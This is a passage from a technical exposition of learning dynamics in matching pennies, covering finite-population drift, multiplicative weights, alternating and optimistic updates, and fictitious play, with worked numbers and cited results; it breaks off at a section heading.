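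### Looking at more than one person

The same mechanism, in which losers adjust faster, arises when people gather more information. Hofbauer and Schlag (2000), in *Sophisticated imitation in cyclic games*, study two large populations whose members meet at random in every round. Between rounds, some individuals observe the results of a finite sample of people in their own role and may change their action. The equilibrium is unstable in this discrete-time model.

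Suppose that a share λ of each population observes one person per round and copies them if they won. The share of Heads among the row players then changes by λx(1 − x)v, as under proportional imitation. Near the centre, u changes by λv/2 and v by −λu/2. This step is at right angles to the line from the centre, so it ends slightly further out, and each round multiplies the squared distance from the centre by 1 + λ²/4. With λ = 1%, the distance grows by about 1.6% per lap.

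If people sample more than one other person, there is a rule under which long-run play cycles closely around the equilibrium. Hofbauer and Schlag state the result more sharply in an earlier working paper, where they find that when few individuals receive information in each round, long-run play is close to equilibrium if and only if the sample is larger than one. The working paper lists "sequential proportional observation" among its keywords. Under a rule of this kind, a person looks at the sampled people one at a time and copies each with a probability that rises from 0 for the worst possible payoff to 1 for the best, stopping after the first copy. In matching pennies, this means copying the first winner in the sample and keeping the old action if everyone in it lost.

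With a sample of two, the second observation matters only if the first person observed lost. That happens with probability (1 − uv)/2 in the row population and (1 + uv)/2 in the column population, so people in the losing population use their second observation more often. The row population moves 1 + (1 − uv)/2 times as fast as it would with one observation, and the column population 1 + (1 + uv)/2 times as fast. To first order in λ, this difference in speed raises ln P by λu²v² per round.

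Close to the centre, the outward push from moving in steps is now stronger than the inward pull, because each round the push adds 9λ²D²/16 to the squared distance D² while the pull removes only about λD⁴/8. Further out the pull is stronger. The two balance at D² = 4.5λ, and play settles on a cycle of that size. If 1% of people observe a sample in each round (λ = 0.01), D is about 0.21 and the share of Heads swings between roughly 39% and 61%. If 0.1% do, it swings between about 47% and 53%. With single observations there is no inward pull, so reducing λ slows the outward spiral without stopping it.

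Larger samples strengthen the pull. In the limit, people keep looking until they find a winner, and the row population moves 2/(1 + uv) times as fast as with one observation. These are the payoff-adjusted dynamics with C = 1 in discrete time. Dividing by the average payoff can therefore be read as people searching until they find a success to copy, even though the search takes longer when successes are rare.

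### When the equations describe a finite population

These results all treat the populations as infinite. Benaïm and Weibull ask how well such equations describe populations of N people in each role. In their model, one randomly drawn person may change action every 1/N units of time, and each switch moves the state by 1/N. The switching probabilities must depend continuously on the state, and not on the date or on N. The differential equation then describes the expected change in the state.

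In a game with two actions per role, the probability that the random process strays from the solution by ε or more at any point in a fixed period is at most 4e^(−cε²N) for large enough N, where c is a positive constant. The bound requires that people revise only a few at a time. *agent based evolutionary game dynamics*, a textbook on simulating such populations, recommends using the solution to approximate early play when revisions are rare and the population is large.

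The guarantee does not hold over unlimited time when N is fixed. Under pure imitation, nobody takes up an action that has disappeared from their group, so the process cannot leave an edge of the square once it reaches one. If people can also switch from either action to the other whenever their group uses both, the process reaches a corner with probability one and stays there. Everyone in each role then plays the same action, even though one side loses every round.

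How long this takes depends on whether the equations have an attractor. If the state starts near one, the random process stays close to it for a time that grows exponentially with N. The payoff-adjusted dynamics have an attractor at the centre of the square. The replicator dynamics have no interior attractor, so nothing brings the state back after chance moves it from one closed orbit to another.

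### Random drift towards the edges

Each of these chance moves lowers P on average, even if payoffs play no role. If x is equally likely to rise or fall by 1/N, the expected value of x(1 − x) falls by 1/N², because the function curves downwards.

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, study an imitation rule whose large-population limit is the replicator dynamics. A randomly chosen person compares payoffs with another random person in the same population, and adopts the other's action with a probability of one half plus a term proportional to the other's payoff minus their own. They call this the local update rule because nobody needs to know the population's average payoff. In their simulations of matching pennies, the state on average spirals away from equilibrium in every finite population.

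Under this rule, the effect of payoffs on the expected value of P cancels exactly, leaving only the effect of chance. Each update lowers the expected value by a fraction 2/N², so a generation of N updates lowers it by a fraction of about 2/N, and it halves about every 0.35N generations. With switching probability (1 + wΔ)/2 and w = 0.5, a small lap takes about 12.6 generations. The expected value of P therefore halves in about 17 generations (1.4 laps) at N = 50 and in about 3,500 generations (275 laps) at N = 10,000. With eight people in each role, it halves in less than three generations, and chance would largely hide the deterministic cycle. However, people in a laboratory know both actions and can return to one that nobody is using.

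Claussen (2007), in *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*, averages the drift over the whole square, weighting every state equally. For the local update rule, P falls by 1/(18N²) per update on average. He proves that the figure is the same, however strongly payoffs count, for every rule that depends smoothly on the payoff difference between two people, including the Fermi rule. This fits with the closed orbits that such rules have in infinite populations, because payoffs only move the state around the orbits and the outward movement comes from chance.

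### Reversing the drift

By contrast, the Moran process, a standard model in population genetics, selects one individual to reproduce at each step, with probability proportional to its fitness 1 − w + wπ, where π is its payoff. The offspring replaces a random member of the same population. Reproduction depends on fitness relative to the population average, and Traulsen and colleagues show that the large-population limit is the payoff-adjusted dynamics with C = (1 − w)/w. Maynard Smith had asked which version of the replicator dynamics describes evolution better, and Traulsen and colleagues answer that it depends on the process at the level of individuals.

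In a finite population, the inward pull of the payoff-adjusted dynamics opposes the outward drift. The pull changes P by an amount of order 1/N per update and the drift by an amount of order 1/N², so the pull is stronger in large populations and the drift in small ones. In simulations at w = 0.3, Traulsen and colleagues found that the average net drift changed sign at a critical population size. This critical size fell as w rose.

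Claussen derives a formula for it. When w is small, payoffs raise P by w²/(450N) per update on average and chance lowers it by 1/(18N²). The two are equal at

N = 25/w².

This gives 2,500 for w = 0.1 and 278 for w = 0.3. The approximation drops a factor of (1 − w)², which matters at w = 0.3. Claussen's full integral gives about 2,020 and 130. Claussen warns that the critical size is approximate, because the transition is gradual and the turning point could be defined in other ways. In his simulations at w = 0.5, play reached the edge after a few generations with N = 50, but spiralled in and stayed near the centre with N = 10,000.

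The reversal requires dividing by the population's average payoff, which makes the losing population move faster. Comparing one's own payoff with the average is not enough. Claussen also considers a version of the Moran process in which the chance of reproducing rises linearly with the gap between the two, and its drift is 1/(18N²), the same as without payoffs.

Even above the critical size, the pull in a Moran process exceeds the drift only where |uv| is greater than about C/√N. Close to the centre, chance has more effect than the pull, because the pull vanishes there and the noise does not. Cremer and colleagues studied the case w = 0.5, where C = 1. In their simulations with N = 100, the distribution of states settled down after about 50 units of time, and by time 100, or about 16 laps, fewer than 0.1% of runs had reached an edge. The expected time to extinction grows exponentially with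 N. Before extinction, the population's typical distance from equilibrium shrinks only as N^(−1/4) as N grows, compared with N^(−1/2) around an equilibrium with an ordinary first-order pull. A population a hundred times larger is only about three times closer to equilibrium.

Cremer and colleagues find that the distribution is nearly flat around the centre. *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* (Denisov, Vershinina and colleagues, 2020) instead finds a dip at the centre surrounded by a ring of higher probability, for the same game with w = 0.3 and populations of 100 and 200. Single runs circle the equilibrium along this ring for a long time before one action dies out. The ring's radius shrinks as 1/√N, while the period of the cycles hardly depends on N.

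The two results differ mainly because Cremer and colleagues treated the noise as equally strong everywhere. It actually weakens as a population becomes lopsided, so the state spends slightly more time away from the centre. With this correction, the rim is at a distance of about C√(2/N) in x and y, which is 0.23 for w = 0.3 and N = 200. This distance has the 1/√N scaling that Denisov and colleagues measured. In this model's deterministic equations, every interior path converges to equilibrium, but the finite population keeps rotating. Lasting rotation in a group of people is therefore compatible with an equilibrium that is asymptotically stable in the large-population equations.

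## Updating in discrete steps: outward spirals

Chance pushes play outwards in a finite population, but play also moves outwards without chance if both sides adjust in rounds, each reacting to what the other did last. The standard rule for this is multiplicative weights. After every round, a player multiplies the weight on each action by an exponential of its payoff, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The step size h sets how much each round's payoffs change the weights.

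In matching pennies Heads earns the row player 2v more than Tails, so one round multiplies the row player's odds of Heads by e^(2hv). For the column player the factor is e^(−2hu). The log odds r and s therefore become

r + 2hv and s − 2hu, where u = tanh(r/2) and v = tanh(s/2).

Multiplicative weights thus follow the replicator equations in jumps of length h, and neither side corrects its direction during a jump.

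### Why every round leads outwards

The replicator dynamics conserve the energy E = 4 ln cosh(r/2) + 4 ln cosh(s/2). Multiplicative weights raise it in every round. Write L(r) for ln cosh(r/2). Its slope is u/2, and it is strictly convex, so it lies above each of its tangents. Hence

L(r + 2hv) ≥ L(r) + huv and L(s − 2hu) ≥ L(s) − huv.

The first inequality is strict unless v = 0, and the second unless u = 0. Adding them cancels the terms in huv, so L(r) + L(s) rises in every round except at the equilibrium, u = v = 0. The proof works for any step size. In the plane of log odds, the energy contours are convex loops and each jump follows the tangent at its starting point, so it lands outside the loop on which it started.

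Near the centre, u is about r/2 and v about s/2, so a round changes (r, s) to (r + hs, s − hr). This multiplies the squared distance from the centre by 1 + h² and rotates the state by arctan h. With h = 0.1 the rotation is 0.0997 radians, so a lap takes about 63 rounds, and the distance grows by a factor of 1.01^(63/2), or about 1.37. With a smaller step the state still spirals outward, but more slowly. With h = 0.01 a lap takes 628 rounds and the distance grows by about 3%.

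Further out, a lap raises E by about 16h times the fraction of the square it encloses. This is the sum of the gains from each round, which to second order in h are 2h²[(1 − u²)v² + (1 − v²)u²]. Small laps therefore gain a constant proportion of their energy, while laps close to the edges gain about 16h.

### Zero-sum games in general

The quantity L(r) + L(s) is the sum of the two players' Kullback–Leibler divergences from equilibrium to their current mixes. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this sum never falls in any zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, and that play moves towards the boundary.

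The reason is again convexity. In one round, a player's divergence changes by the logarithm of an average of exponentials, minus h times what the equilibrium mix would have earned. That logarithm is at least h times what the current mix earns. The two players' current payoffs add to zero, and so do the payoffs of their equilibrium mixes, because each equilibrium mix earns a fixed amount whatever the opponent does. The total change in divergence therefore cannot be negative.

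Bailey and Piliouras extend the result to players with different or decreasing step sizes, to other follow-the-regularised-leader rules and to networks of zero-sum games. If no equilibrium uses every action, play approaches the smallest face of the state space that contains all the equilibria.

Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently reached the same conclusion and showed why the energy cannot level off. If the energy stayed below some limit, the state would remain in a closed ring that excludes both the equilibrium and the edges. On that ring, the energy rises by at least a fixed positive amount each round, so it would eventually pass the limit.

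Play does not settle in a corner either. Cheung finds that in games with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium, at least two actions keep returning from near extinction when the steps are small. This happens in matching pennies because the losing side's log odds move back by about 2h in every round spent near a corner. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, play under multiplicative weights does not stay within any reasonable range of the equilibrium.

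These results assume that each player learns the opponent's mix, or at least the payoff it implies. If each player sees only the coin the other shows, r and s jump by 2h up or down at random. The average jump is the same as before, but because the energy is convex, the randomness adds to its expected rise. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that when players' choices are random, play concentrates around pairs of fixed actions, the opposite of the equilibrium prediction for matching pennies.

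### Averages that converge while play does not

As on a closed orbit, the change in r determines the average of v. Over T rounds, that average is the change in r divided by 2hT, so the column player's average share of Heads tends to one half whenever r grows more slowly than T, even if r grows without limit.

The usual guarantee, a bound on regret, is too weak to show this. Regret is the amount by which a player falls behind the best single action in hindsight. For a fixed step size h, Cheung bounds the regret per round over T rounds by 2h plus a constant divided by hT, so the bound never falls below 2h. A player who knows T in advance can choose h in proportion to 1/√T, which brings average play within about 1/√T of equilibrium.

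Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that regret per round can vanish even with a fixed step size. They studied gradient descent, which adds payoffs to a running total and projects it onto the square, in games with two actions per player. After finitely many rounds, at least one player is always using a single action. A measure of distance from equilibrium in the running totals then rises by a constant amount per lap, and the length of a lap is proportional to that distance. The number of laps therefore grows as √T, and so does total regret. In one matching pennies example, regret grows at exactly this rate.

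The same reasoning applies to multiplicative weights in matching pennies. A wide lap adds about 16h to E and takes about (E + 5.5)/h rounds. After n laps E is about 16hn, so the next lap takes roughly 16n rounds and the first n laps take about 8n². Over T rounds, E therefore grows as √T, the log odds can grow no faster, and the error of the average shrinks as 1/√T. From (0.8, 0.5) with h = 0.1, 10,000 rounds contain roughly 33 laps. By then each action's share drops below one in 100 billion on every lap, while the average share of Heads over the whole run is within 0.01 of one half.

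### Three maps with the same limit

Multiplicative weights are only one of several step-by-step rules that approach the replicator dynamics as the step shrinks. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, compare them with two others:

- **Biological reproduction** multiplies each action's share by 1 + h times its payoff, then rescales.
- **Pairwise proportional imitation** adds h times the replicator growth to each share. This is also the simplest way to solve the equations numerically, known as Euler's method.

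Their test case is a single-population congestion game, where people do better by choosing the less common action and the replicator dynamics converge to the mixed equilibrium. Biological reproduction converges for every step size. Imitation always converges when steps are small, but large steps can destabilise the equilibrium and can lead to chaos if the equilibrium is near an even split. Under multiplicative weights, every equilibrium becomes unstable once the step is large enough, and chaos eventually follows unless the gains from leaving the two actions are equal.

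Matching pennies offers no safe step size for any of the three. Near the centre they all reduce to the same linear map, so each multiplies the squared distance by 1 + h². Biological reproduction, which always converges in the congestion game, multiplies the product P = x(1 − x)y(1 − y) in each round by

(1 − h²u²)(1 − h²v²)/(1 − h²u²v²)².

For h below 1 this factor is less than 1 everywhere except at the equilibrium, so P keeps falling and the state spirals out.

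The maps differ near the corners. Under imitation, the share of a rare action is multiplied by 1 − 2h each round when the action does badly and by 1 + 2h when it does well. With h = 0.1, an action that has declined for ten rounds needs more than twelve to recover. Each stay near a corner therefore lasts about 1.22 times as long as the one before, so recent stays always make up a large part of the history. As a result, the average share of Heads never settles. In the long run it swings between about 0.4 and 0.6, and for small h the limits are roughly 1/2 − h and 1/2 + h. Under the other two maps, rare actions shrink and recover at the same rate, which removes this effect.

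Simulating the continuous equations with Euler's method therefore produces an outward spiral that is absent from their exact solution. Cheung stresses that the errors accumulate however small the step. More accurate solvers can err in the other direction. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, with steps of 0.5, shrinks small orbits by about 0.13% per lap, which resembles slow convergence. Hofbauer advises against the usual solvers for this reason. A simple check is to track P, which should stay constant. Computing in log odds also helps, because a computer rounds a share very close to 1 to exactly 1, and under any of these rules the other action then never returns.

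If people adjust in rounds, as in models of imitation by sampling, the steps are part of the model and the outward spiral is one of its predictions.

### Taking turns

The spiral closes again if the two sides update alternately. Suppose the row player moves first and the column player then reacts to the row player's new mix. Near the centre, r becomes r + hs, and s becomes s − h(r + hs). In matrix form, the state is multiplied by

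| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **New r** | 1 | h |
| **New s** | −h | 1 − h² |

The determinant is 1 × (1 − h²) + h² = 1, so the map preserves area. For h below 2 its eigenvalues are complex numbers of size 1, so the state rotates without spiralling in or out. The quantity r² + hrs + s² stays constant, so the states lie on a tilted ellipse. With h = 0.1, the ellipse's long axis is about 5% longer than its short one, and a lap takes 62.8 rounds.

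The full map also preserves area, because each half of the round shifts one coordinate by an amount that depends only on the other. When both sides move at once, the area of a small patch grows by a factor of 1 + 16h²P per round.

In 1996 Hofbauer proposed an alternating scheme as the natural discrete version of the replicator dynamics for two populations. Both populations follow the biological rule with a constant C added to all payoffs, but one adjusts at even dates and the other at odd dates. The effective step is of order 1/C. Hofbauer proved that the scheme preserves volume in games of any size. In simulations of the battle of the sexes, the orbits seemed to lie on smooth closed curves, which surprised Hofbauer because maps of this type typically have chaotic regions.

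Physicists had long used alternating updates to compute the motion of planets and molecules. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) identifies alternating gradient descent with one of their standard methods, leapfrog integration, and proves that players who use it have bounded regret when their choices are unconstrained. *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras, 2022) studies a family of rules for players who choose probabilities, including multiplicative weights. Alternating updates nearly conserve the energy, which simultaneous updates raise. They come even closer to conserving a modified energy, which in matching pennies is E + 2huv up to smaller terms. The correction 2huv is 2h times the row player's average payoff, so it stays small everywhere and the energy can drift very little.

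The size of the log odds controls the error of the time average, so a better bound on the drift gives a faster rate for averages. Wibisono and colleagues showed that the duality gap of average play after T rounds is at most of order T^(−2/3), compared with T^(−1/2) for simultaneous updates. Katona, Wang and Wibisono (2024), in *A Symplectic Analysis of Alternating Mirror Descent*, improved this to T^(−4/5) by adding further terms to the modified energy. Nan and Kroer (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent*, reached (log T)/T by letting the number of correction terms grow with log T and choosing a step size proportional to 1/log T. They also provide a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Their result covers alternating multiplicative weights in every finite two-player zero-sum game, including games whose equilibria lie on the boundary.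 All of these rates are for average play, while current play in matching pennies keeps circling.

### Anticipating the opponent

For current play to converge, the rule must more than cancel the outward push of each step. Optimistic multiplicative weights do this by counting the latest payoff twice and subtracting the one before. The row player's log odds become

r + 2hv + 2h(v − v₋),

where v₋ is the value of v in the previous round, and the column player's become s − 2hu − 2h(u − u₋). The last term in each expression treats the opponent's latest change as a forecast of the next one. When the row player leans towards Heads, v is falling, so the correction lowers r. Near the centre it is about −h²r, and for the column player it is about −h²s. On its own, this would shrink the distance from equilibrium by a fraction h² per round. The outward push of a simultaneous step adds only h²/2, so the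 net effect is an inward pull of h²/2.

Extra-gradient rules achieve the same thing with a trial step. Both players work out where an ordinary update would take them, then return to their starting point and update against the opponent's trial mix. For h = 0.1, the linearised maps give the following comparison near the centre:

| Way of updating | Rounds per lap | Distance after one lap, relative to the start |
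|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 63.0 | 1.37 |
| Alternating | 62.8 | 1.00 |
| Optimistic | 62.4 | 0.73 |
| Extra-gradient | 62.4 | 0.73 |

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, explain the pattern by imagining players who could react to the opponent's next mix instead of the last one. Such updates would always lower the energy, by the reverse of the convexity argument above. Players can't make these updates, because each player's next mix would depend on the other's, but optimistic and extra-gradient rules approximate them. In harmonic games, which include matching pennies, both rules converge at a geometric rate if the step is small enough and the game meets a regularity condition. When the game consists of pairwise interactions, the ordinary simultaneous rule moves away from equilibrium at a geometric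 rate within any region that excludes the boundary.

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that current play under optimistic multiplicative weights converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) extends this result to smooth problems in which one side minimises a convex function and the other maximises a concave one.

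How fast play converges depends on where the equilibrium lies. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) shows that each round lowers the divergence from equilibrium by an amount proportional to h² times the variance of the players' payoffs across their own actions. In matching pennies this variance is (1 − u²)v² + (1 − v²)u², which also drives the outward spiral of the simultaneous rule. It is close to zero near the corners, where each player uses one action nearly all the time.

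Play soon leaves the corners and converges geometrically if the equilibrium is at the centre, but an equilibrium near a corner keeps play mostly in the region where the pull is weakest. Lazarsfeld and colleagues simulated two such games for 1,500 rounds with a step size of 0.2. Convergence was much slower when the equilibrium had each side playing one action 90% of the time than when it had an even split. Their bound on the geometric rate shrinks exponentially as the smallest equilibrium probability approaches zero, and they prove that this dependence is unavoidable.

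This is why the time current play needs to converge has no upper limit that holds for all games with two actions per player. For every horizon T there is a game in which the two players' probabilities together differ from equilibrium by at least one third throughout the first T rounds. The duality gap can be small even far from equilibrium, because the players may still have little to gain there. From an even start, the smallest gap up to round T is at most of order √(log T/T), which improves on the T^(−1/6) bound of Cai and colleagues. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), it remains open whether some other rule can converge geometrically at a rate that depends only on the number of actions.

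## Fictitious play and the best-response dynamic

Under multiplicative weights, players put more probability on an action as its cumulative payoff grows. Under fictitious play, they put all of it on the action that would have earned the most against the opponent's past play. In matching pennies, the row player plays Heads if the column player has played Heads more often than Tails, and the column player plays Tails if the row player has played Heads more often than Tails.

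G. W. Brown proposed fictitious play around 1950 as a way to solve zero-sum games. *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2013) describes players going through the rounds in their heads, guessing how the opponent will react and reacting in turn. The rule can also describe people who actually play the rounds, if each assumes that the opponent follows a fixed mixed strategy.

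The best-response dynamic is a continuous-time model for populations. At every moment a small share of the people in each role reconsider, and they all take the action that currently pays better. The state therefore moves towards the corner given by the current best responses:

u' = sgn(v) − u and v' = −sgn(u) − v,

where sgn is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. When u or v is zero, one population is indifferent and any mix is a best response for it. In matching pennies, a path crosses these lines without stopping, so ties do not matter until the state reaches the centre.

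### One path at two speeds

After t rounds of fictitious play, x and y are the frequencies of Heads so far, which are also the players' beliefs about each other. The next round moves x by a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the distance to the row player's latest choice. In continuous time, this becomes

dx/dt = (best response − x)/t.

Setting τ = ln t gives dx/dτ = t · dx/dt, which cancels the factor 1/t and turns the equation into the best-response dynamic. Berger (2003), in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, points out that this change of time scale leaves the shape of the paths unchanged. In the original time t, beliefs move more slowly as play continues, because each new round is a smaller part of the record. Rounds 100 to 1,000 move beliefs as far along the path as rounds 10 to 100 did.

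### A spiral with ever shorter turns

When u and v are both positive, the state heads straight for the bottom right corner, where u = 1 and v = −1. The two equations are u' = 1 − u and v' = −1 − v, so (u + v)' = −(u + v). In the bottom right quarter of the square, the target is the bottom left corner, and (u − v)' = −(u − v). The other two quarters work the same way. The duality gap D = |u| + |v| therefore satisfies

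D' = −D, so D(τ) = D(0)e^(−τ).

Every path converges to the centre, which is asymptotically stable.

Suppose the state is at u = 0 and v = a, with a positive. Until the path reaches v = 0, the state τ units of time later is u = 1 − e^(−τ) and v = (1 + a)e^(−τ) − 1. The path reaches v = 0 when e^(−τ) = 1/(1 + a), at which point u = a/(1 + a). Each quarter turn therefore adds 1 to the reciprocal of the distance from the centre, which here rises from 1/a to 1/a + 1. A path that starts at the middle of the top edge, where a = 1, crosses the centre lines at distances 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The quarter turn from 1/n to 1/(n + 1) takes ln(1 + 1/n) units of time, so the first three laps take 1.61, 0.59 and 0.37.

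From (0.8, 0.5), the best-response path passes through (0.5, 0.31), (0.36, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.61) and reaches (0.59, 0.5) after one lap, whereas the replicator path returns to (0.8, 0.5). The best-response dynamic also moves towards the centre much faster than the payoff-adjusted replicator dynamics. It halves a distance of 0.2 in five quarter turns, while the payoff-adjusted dynamics take about 48 laps with a background payoff of 2. Best-responders do not slow down near the equilibrium, because even a tiny payoff difference makes everyone who reconsiders choose the same action.

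*Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero–Sum Games* (Hofbauer and Sorin, 2006) gives a short proof that the gap shrinks at the same rate in every finite zero-sum game. The gap is A − B, where A is the most the row player can earn against the column player's current mix, and B is the least the row player's current mix can earn against any column strategy. As the two mixes move towards the current best responses, A changes at the rate m − A and B at the rate m − B, where m is the row player's payoff when the two best responses meet. The payoff m cancels, so the gap shrinks at a rate equal to its own size. On the time scale of fictitious play, it falls as 1/t. The paper extends the argument to games with infinitely many actions, where the gap falls at least as fast, and obtains a new proof that such games have a value.

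### The same diamond for ever

The spiral comes entirely from averaging. Let U = tu and V = tv, which measure how far Heads leads Tails in each player's record. In continuous fictitious play,

dU/dt = sgn(V) and dV/dt = −sgn(U).

Along any path |U| + |V| stays constant, so (U, V) travels around a diamond with corners on the axes. If the diamond has size S, each side takes S units of time and a lap takes 4S. Each player switches actions every 2S units of time. Beliefs equal the position on the diamond divided by t, so they approach the centre only because t grows.

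With unequal payoffs, the path of cumulative payoffs is lopsided but still a closed quadrilateral, with one side for each cell. If the row player earns 5 instead of 1 when both coins show Heads, the path spends 1/8 of each lap on the (Heads, Heads) side, 3/8 on (Heads, Tails), 3/8 on (Tails, Tails) and 1/8 on (Tails, Heads). These are the frequencies of the four cells in equilibrium, where x = 1/2 and y = 1/4.

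The diamond also connects best responses to the replicator dynamics. Under the replicator, the log odds of Heads, r and s, change at the rates r' = 2 tanh(s/2) and s' = −2 tanh(r/2). Far from the centre these rates are close to 2 sgn(s) and −2 sgn(r), so the closed orbits there are diamonds with rounded corners when drawn in log odds. The time average of v up to time t is the change in r divided by 2t. Like a belief in fictitious play, this average is a position on a fixed loop divided by the length of the record.

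This holds well beyond matching pennies. Under the replicator dynamics, a player's current mix is a smoothed best response to the opponent's average mix, and the smoothing weakens over time. Replicator averages therefore have the same long-run behaviour as best-response paths, which is how *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* explains their convergence. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) traces the connection to work by Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat in 2009 and finds that it still holds when players observe their payoffs with random errors.

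### Playing in rounds

When the game is played in rounds, the diamond grows. The table shows fictitious play when each player starts with an imaginary half round in which the other played Heads, which prevents ties. "Size" is |U| + |V| after the round, and the last column divides it by the number of rounds played, including the imaginary half round.

| Round | Row plays | Column plays | U | V | Size | Gap in beliefs |
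|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1 | Heads | Tails | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | Tails | Tails | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | −0.5 | −2.5 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | −1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | Tails | Heads | −2.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 6 | Tails | Heads | −3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 7 | Heads | Heads | −2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.53 |
| 8 | Heads | Heads | −1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.47 |
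| 9 | Heads | Heads | −0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 10 | Heads | Heads | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.48 |
| 11 | Heads | Tails | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 0.43 |
| 12 | Heads | Tails | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.40 |

The size grows only when the lead switches between Heads and Tails in a player's record. In round 6, for example, the column player's record goes from slightly too few Heads to slightly too many. In continuous time the row player would switch to Heads at the moment of balance, but in discrete rounds the row player plays Tails once more, so the path overshoots the corner of the diamond.

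Starting beliefs affect how large each overshoot is, but not the total over a lap. If V falls from δ to δ − 1 as it crosses zero, with δ between 0 and 1, the size rises by 2 − 2δ. When V later climbs back through zero, it moves from δ − 1 to δ and the size rises by 2δ. Together the two crossings add 2, and the two crossings of U add another 2, so each lap adds 4.

The size corresponds to the energy in the replicator dynamics. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) defines a similar energy for zero-sum games and shows that it never decreases under ordinary fictitious play. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes that the energy stays constant as long as players repeat their actions. How fast it grows therefore depends on how often they switch.

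In the table, the successive cells last 1, 2, 3 and 4 rounds, and the pattern continues without end. After k such runs, k(k + 1)/2 rounds have passed and the size is k + 1. The size is therefore close to √(2t), and the duality gap is close to

√(2/t).

Round 10,000 falls in the 141st run, when the gap is about 0.014. By then the players have gone round the square about 35 times, nearly the same number as under multiplicative weights in the previous section. The counts are close because, far from the centre, multiplicative weights put almost all the weight on the action with the better record, so their log odds move like U and V.

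### Ties, turns and memory

If players start without any beliefs, U and V are whole numbers, and every change of lead passes through an exact tie. What a tied player does then sets the speed of convergence:

| A tied player | Size added per lap | Gap after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| keeps the old action | 8 | 2/√t |
| always takes Heads | 4 | √(2/t) |
| tosses a coin | 4 on average | about √(2/t) |
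| changes action at once | 0 | a constant divided by t |

In 2014 Daskalakis and Pan worked through the slowest of these cases in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*. They used payoffs of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, which give the same best responses as matching pennies, and broke each tie to make the gap as large as possible. After 30 rounds the row player has used both actions equally often, but the column player has used one of them only 10 times. At the opposite extreme, if a tied player switches immediately, play repeats the same eight rounds forever.

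Changing the order of moves can also close the diamond. Brandt and colleagues report that the players update in turn in Brown's original version, although they move at the same time in nearly all later work. If the column player reacts to a record that already includes the row player's latest choice, crossings of V still enlarge the diamond, but crossings of U shrink it by the same amount over a lap. From the starting beliefs in the table, play settles into a six-round loop in which the column player, who has fresher information, wins four rounds. This depends on there being no ties, since the slow sequences that Daskalakis and Pan construct also exist when players alternate.

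Players can also stop the growth by counting the latest round twice, as in optimistic multiplicative weights. In matching pennies, each player then anticipates a change of lead by one round, and large diamonds shrink. From the beliefs in the table, play cycles forever through the four cells, one round each. The size never exceeds 2, so the gap is at most 2/t. *Optimism Without Regularization* analyses this rule by the same method, tracking the energy of the cumulative payoffs.

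Hofbauer and Sorin consider a version in which players gradually forget, so each round counts ρ times as much as the next, with ρ slightly below 1. Beliefs then enter a small neighbourhood of equilibrium, but the equilibrium is generally unstable. In matching pennies, each quarter turn shrinks the gap D by about D² and overshooting widens it by about 1 − ρ, so D settles near √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99, the gap stays at about 0.1 and each cycle takes about 40 rounds, however long play lasts.

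### Beliefs settle while actions cycle

In ordinary fictitious play, the players' beliefs converge but their actions keep cycling. Each player chooses a definite action in every round, so current play is always at a corner of the square, and it moves only clockwise from corner to corner. In the tie-free example, the row player's runs of a single action last 1, 5, 9 and 13 rounds and the column player's last 3, 7 and 11, so each run is four rounds longer than that player's previous one.

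Someone who predicted that the row player would repeat their last action would be wrong only about 70 times in 10,000 rounds. Neither player notices this pattern because each tracks only how often the other has chosen each action. This illustrates Fudenberg and Kreps's objection that the equilibrium describes the players' beliefs but describes their actions poorly.

Fictitious play does avoid the worst feature of their example, that one player wins every round. Hofbauer and Sorin prove that average payoffs converge to the value of the game when players move simultaneously. In the tie-free example, the column player wins 5,030 of the first 10,000 rounds and the row player 4,970. The frequency of each of the four cells also tends to one quarter, as in equilibrium.

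### Convergence proofs and Karlin's conjecture

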